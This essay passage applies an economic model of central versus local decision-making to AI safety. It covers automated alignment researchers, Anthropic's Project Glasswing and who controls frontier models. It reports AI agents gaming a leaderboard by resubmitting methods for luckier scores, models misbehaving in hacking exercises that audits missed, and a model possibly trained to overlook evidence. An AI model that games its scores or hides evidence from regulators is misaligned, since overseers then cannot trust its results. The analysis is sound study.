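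Now suppose that AI can learn what she knows from sales records and recordings of her at work. Headquarters can then own both the ovens and the knowledge, and can run the two cafés together. Let λ be the number of times more valuable this coordination makes a little extra effort. Let *a* be the share of that effort's value that the manager could realize alone, compared with working with headquarters on her own café. Leaving out the part of her reward that is the same in both cases, her reward for a little extra effort is proportional to

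- λ/6 if headquarters owns both cafés
- 1/6 + *a*/2 if she owns hers.

Multiplying both by six shows that central ownership gives her more reason to work if

λ > 1 + 3*a*.

Headquarters always has more reason to work when it owns everything, so central ownership produces the larger surplus whenever this condition holds. If *a* is 0.5, the condition holds only when coordination makes effort more than 2.5 times as valuable. If she can achieve nothing alone, any gain from coordination is enough.

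The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If λ were 2 in the same example, the managers would work less under central ownership, but the extra effort from headquarters might still make up for it. So a coordination gain below the threshold does not prove that local ownership is better.

Headquarters may also be unable to keep track of every café, even if it has all the data. If it can process only *K* cafés out of *N*, and the managers are all alike, the condition becomes

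λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + *a*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

With ten cafés and *a* at 0.5, the second bracket is about 1.6.

| Cafés that headquarters can process | Coordination gain that is enough |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 8.1 |

Doubling headquarters' capacity halves the threshold. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to raise that capacity a good deal, since a model can already process hundreds of pages at once and look up more as needed.

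Their evidence comes mainly from shops. In the 1980s a computer system at the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies told each branch when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of American retail spending in 1982 but only about a quarter in 2017. These figures fit the model, although cheap imports, motorways and better lorries may also have helped the big chains. The chains also still competed with each other, so a chain whose headquarters gave bad orders could lose customers to a better-run rival.

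The model is about firms, and it leaves out harm to people outside the business. One café's mistake can't destroy the other, and everyone agrees on what they are trying to produce. We therefore can't use it to judge whether one authority would be better than five developers at avoiding a catastrophe.

As a loose analogy, though, *a* differs between kinds of safety work. A team that studies how models deceive people can get most of the value of its work without central direction, so its *a* is high and central direction would have to offer a great deal to be justified. A developer that delays a dangerous model alone may achieve almost nothing if four rivals release theirs, so its *a* is close to zero and a modest gain from coordination would justify a common rule.

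### What the model's designers expect to hold out

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list several forces that could keep decisions local. People are still better at some physical and social tasks, and often at rare cases, where AI has few examples to learn from. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that in medicine, safety-critical errors matter most in rare cases. The same may be true of AI safety, since a catastrophe would be the rarest case, but human experts have no examples of it either.

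Even if AI made every decision, some decisions would have to be made locally. A rover on Mars cannot wait for instructions from Earth, and no contract between two machines can cover everything that might happen. People may also insist on a human judge or pilot, and the law may limit mergers or the pooling of personal data. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect the technical obstacles to shrink as AI improves, so they predict much more centralization eventually. But they allow that local decisions may work better in periods of turbulence and innovation, and AI development in 2026 fits that description.

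They also mention that transferable knowledge can move outwards from the centre. If a headquarters can write down what it knows, its branches can use that knowledge without being told what to do. For example, a developer that published a reliable test for deception would make independent laboratories more capable without directing them.

### Knowledge that nobody has yet

In the café example, the manager knows what her customers want before headquarters collects that knowledge. Hayek's defenders reply that much of the most valuable knowledge doesn't exist until someone acts.

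The Cosmos Institute essay starts with a bank manager who senses that something is wrong when a local business owner asks for more time to repay a loan. The essay grants that a model might learn to spot the same cues from video, as self-driving cars have learned to drive, a skill Polanyi thought no theory of the motor car could replace. But it argues that somebody still has to choose what to record, and the model can't learn what a handshake meant if the recording leaves it out.

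This is the weaker half of the essay's case. A bank could start recording handshakes once someone suspected that they mattered. It could also compare the model's predictions with the manager's over a thousand loans. If the model's were right more often, the bank would have little reason to mind that the model lacked information from handshakes.

The essay's other main example is harder to answer. In 1979 Akio Morita, a co-founder of Sony, launched the Walkman even though the company's surveys consistently suggested that nobody wanted a tape player that couldn't record. People came to want one partly because it existed. More survey data would not have helped, because the preference did not exist yet.

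A planner with AI could still have made a few thousand Walkmans and watched whether they sold. Morita himself was at the top of a large organization and overruled his colleagues, so his example does not obviously support leaving decisions to the person on the spot. But he could not stop other companies from trying something else. If he had been wrong, Sony would have lost some money and the rest of the industry could have carried on.

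In *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, Zou (2025) accepts that AI strengthens the case for some kinds of planning, such as logistics, but argues that it does not refute Hayek's main point. Prediction is different from discovery, and a simulated price differs from one that people arrived at by risking their own property. A comprehensive AI planner would also depend on people telling it the truth and not gaming its measures, and somebody would have to choose its goal. Zou would use AI to help many separate people make discoveries in a competitive market.

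This reply to the café model is strong for an economy but weaker for safety research, because finding out whether a training method makes a model more honest requires an experiment but no buying or selling. An authority with enough AI researchers could run thousands of these experiments.

### AI agents as safety researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tried this on a small scale at Anthropic. They chose ten faults that researchers already know how to measure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to comply with a harmful request). For each fault, five AI agents worked in parallel to improve a small open model. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one processor and posted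 the result for the other four to see. A leaderboard ranked every method. The agents could not copy a stronger model's behaviour, and Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made the small model noticeably less capable.

They measured a method's success by how much of the gap to a perfect score it closed. The best methods closed between 26 per cent of the gap, for sycophancy, and 96 per cent, for reward hacking (exploiting a loophole in the goal instead of doing what the user wants). These methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

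For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven, and the agents took a little over six hours on average to get ahead. Giving the agents a researcher's idea to start from did not help. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers were paid $150.

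The contest was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The agents could test about 150 methods and keep the best, whereas each researcher submitted an idea and never saw how it performed. The size of the agents' lead also depends on whether they are compared with the average human proposal or the best one. On deception, according to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the researchers closed an average of 20 per cent, but the agents' lead over the best human proposal was only 20 per cent. The result is still impressive, and it weakens the claim that a central office cannot discover anything for itself.

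However, the agents were competing and copying one another inside a single organization, not obeying a plan. The leaderboard functioned partly as a price by showing which methods were worth pursuing. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum where agents shared results on sycophancy, the share of the gap closed fell from 23 to 17 per cent. Each condition was run only once, so the result is only suggestive, but Polanyi would have expected it of helpers who could no longer see the jigsaw.

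Competing agents that are copies of one model also tend to propose similar ideas. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of the proposals were versions of one published technique. This did little visible harm to their scores, and agents that explored more widely did not do better overall. When Chen and colleagues accepted only novel methods, the winner did much better in an independent audit for power seeking but worse in the audit for sycophancy. So variety isn't always worth pursuing when everyone can see the score, but it matters more when the score may be measuring the wrong thing.

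The main limit on the result is that somebody has to build the tests first. Chen and colleagues point out that the agents have no score to improve if a fault is too new or too rare for a test to exist. Anthropic's audits before release had failed to show how seriously its models would misbehave in the hacking exercises, so agents told to improve the audit scores would have had little reason to fix the misbehavior. Engineers, testers and customers who run into a new fault are the most likely to notice it, so their local knowledge remains useful even if AI does all the research that follows.

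Judging work that has no score is also harder. In *TASTE*, the best AI model agreed with confident experts about safety proposals only 60 per cent of the time. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that automated research could persuade people that a dangerous model is safe even if no AI agent is trying to sabotage the work. A monitor caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts that Chen and colleagues examined. In most of these cases, the agent had resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score. Repeated submissions are easy to spot on a leaderboard, but the equivalent in an argument about whether a model can be trusted might not be.

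### Flaws found centrally and fixed locally

Computer security is a larger test of what a central AI can do with other people's problems. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which uses its Claude Mythos model to look for security flaws in important software. Much of this software is open source. Anyone can read its code, and small groups of maintainers, many of them volunteers, look after it.

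The search for flaws went very well. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Anthropic's public ledger listed 37,966 possible flaws by 2 November, nearly 12,000 more than in early September. It marked only 217 as fixed, up 15 over the same period. VulnCheck calls this a "staggering failure", but it sells data about security flaws and so has a commercial interest in the subject.

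The figure of 217 is too harsh on maintainers. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared VulnCheck's numbers with Anthropic's and found that maintainers had released patches for 629 of the flaws, whether or not they had replied to the report. Maintainers also cannot fairly be blamed for flaws they had not been told about. Anthropic (2026) had told them about 5,087 flaws in 680 projects, so they had patched about 12 per cent of those reported.

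Much of the delay came before the reports reached them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) explains that people had been able to check only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. In terms of the café model, AI greatly increased how much code headquarters could read, but not how many findings its staff could check.

The comparison gives some support to Hayek. Code is written down, so a central AI can search it without asking anyone. Whether a flaw matters can depend on how people actually use the program, which the maintainers are more likely to know. VulnCheck cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5 per cent of flaws as critical or high in severity, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports described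 no security flaw at all. (Maintainers may also play down flaws that embarrass them, so the gap doesn't prove that Claude was always wrong.)

But a low number of fixes is poor evidence that maintainers have knowledge the centre lacks. They may agree with a report but have no time to act on it. Anthropic's first update on the project reports that companies with their own engineers fixed flaws faster. One release from Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual, and Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. These companies could pay people who knew the code to work on it.

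Careful checking seems to help as well. Cornelißen runs a much smaller search that verifies each flaw before reporting it to a maintainer with evidence. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80 per cent of them. A central body that wanted more fixes might do better to pay for maintainers and checkers than to find another 10,000 flaws. AI may soon write and test most of the patches too, but somebody who knows the program will still have to decide whether a patch breaks something users rely on.

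### Who would own the planner's AI

Anthropic chose which open-source projects to scan and which companies could use its model to scan their own code. It had that role because it had the model, without any government appointing it. Most of the planning that AI makes possible would likewise be done by whoever has the model.

Acemoglu foresaw part of this in a 2023 Project Syndicate article. He thinks AI socialism is only a superficial criticism of Hayek, partly because Hayek was concerned with how people create information as well as how they process it. A planner with perfect information could also use it cruelly. Acemoglu writes that Stalin knew enough to work out the right allocations during the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s, and used that knowledge to take as much grain as possible.

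Acemoglu is more worried that markets may stop being decentralized. A few large companies develop the most capable models, and a large part of humanity could end up getting its information from the same model. He concludes that preserving decentralization may require regulation, which turns the usual use of Hayek's argument "on its head – or at least on its side". Brynjolfsson and Hitzig share this concern, because companies that gain economic power can use it to lobby governments and shape what the public reads.

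Regulators don't know the right number of AI companies either, as a follower of Hayek could point out, but they don't need to choose a number. They can make rules that let customers move their data to a rival, or that stop the largest developers from buying one another. Such rules apply to everyone and don't fix how many companies there will be. They may also keep more developers in a dangerous race, so anyone who worries mainly about careless releases will want them only alongside strict safety rules.

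Outsiders can already share some of the advantage in safety research, because Anthropic has published the software that ran its automated researchers. Running five agents for 48 hours at $4 an hour each costs $960, plus processors, which a university could afford. But universities and governments cannot use such agents on a developer's unreleased models without the developer's permission. In one experiment that required this access, Chen and colleagues had a weaker Claude model retrain an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours it closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released.

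Governments would gain most from using AI to read developers' reports. A regulator could ask every developer for far more information than its staff could study, then have a model search for details, such as a filter that skips long documents, and connect them with what a government biologist knows. That would remove one of the better objections to relying on reports. Developers could leave such details out, so the regulator would still need inspections and protection for employees who speak up.

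The regulator would probably also have to rent the model from one of the companies it was regulating. A developer's model might overlook evidence against that developer, by accident or because someone had trained it to. The regulator could guard against this by giving the same documents to a competitor's model, as long as the developer still had a competitor.
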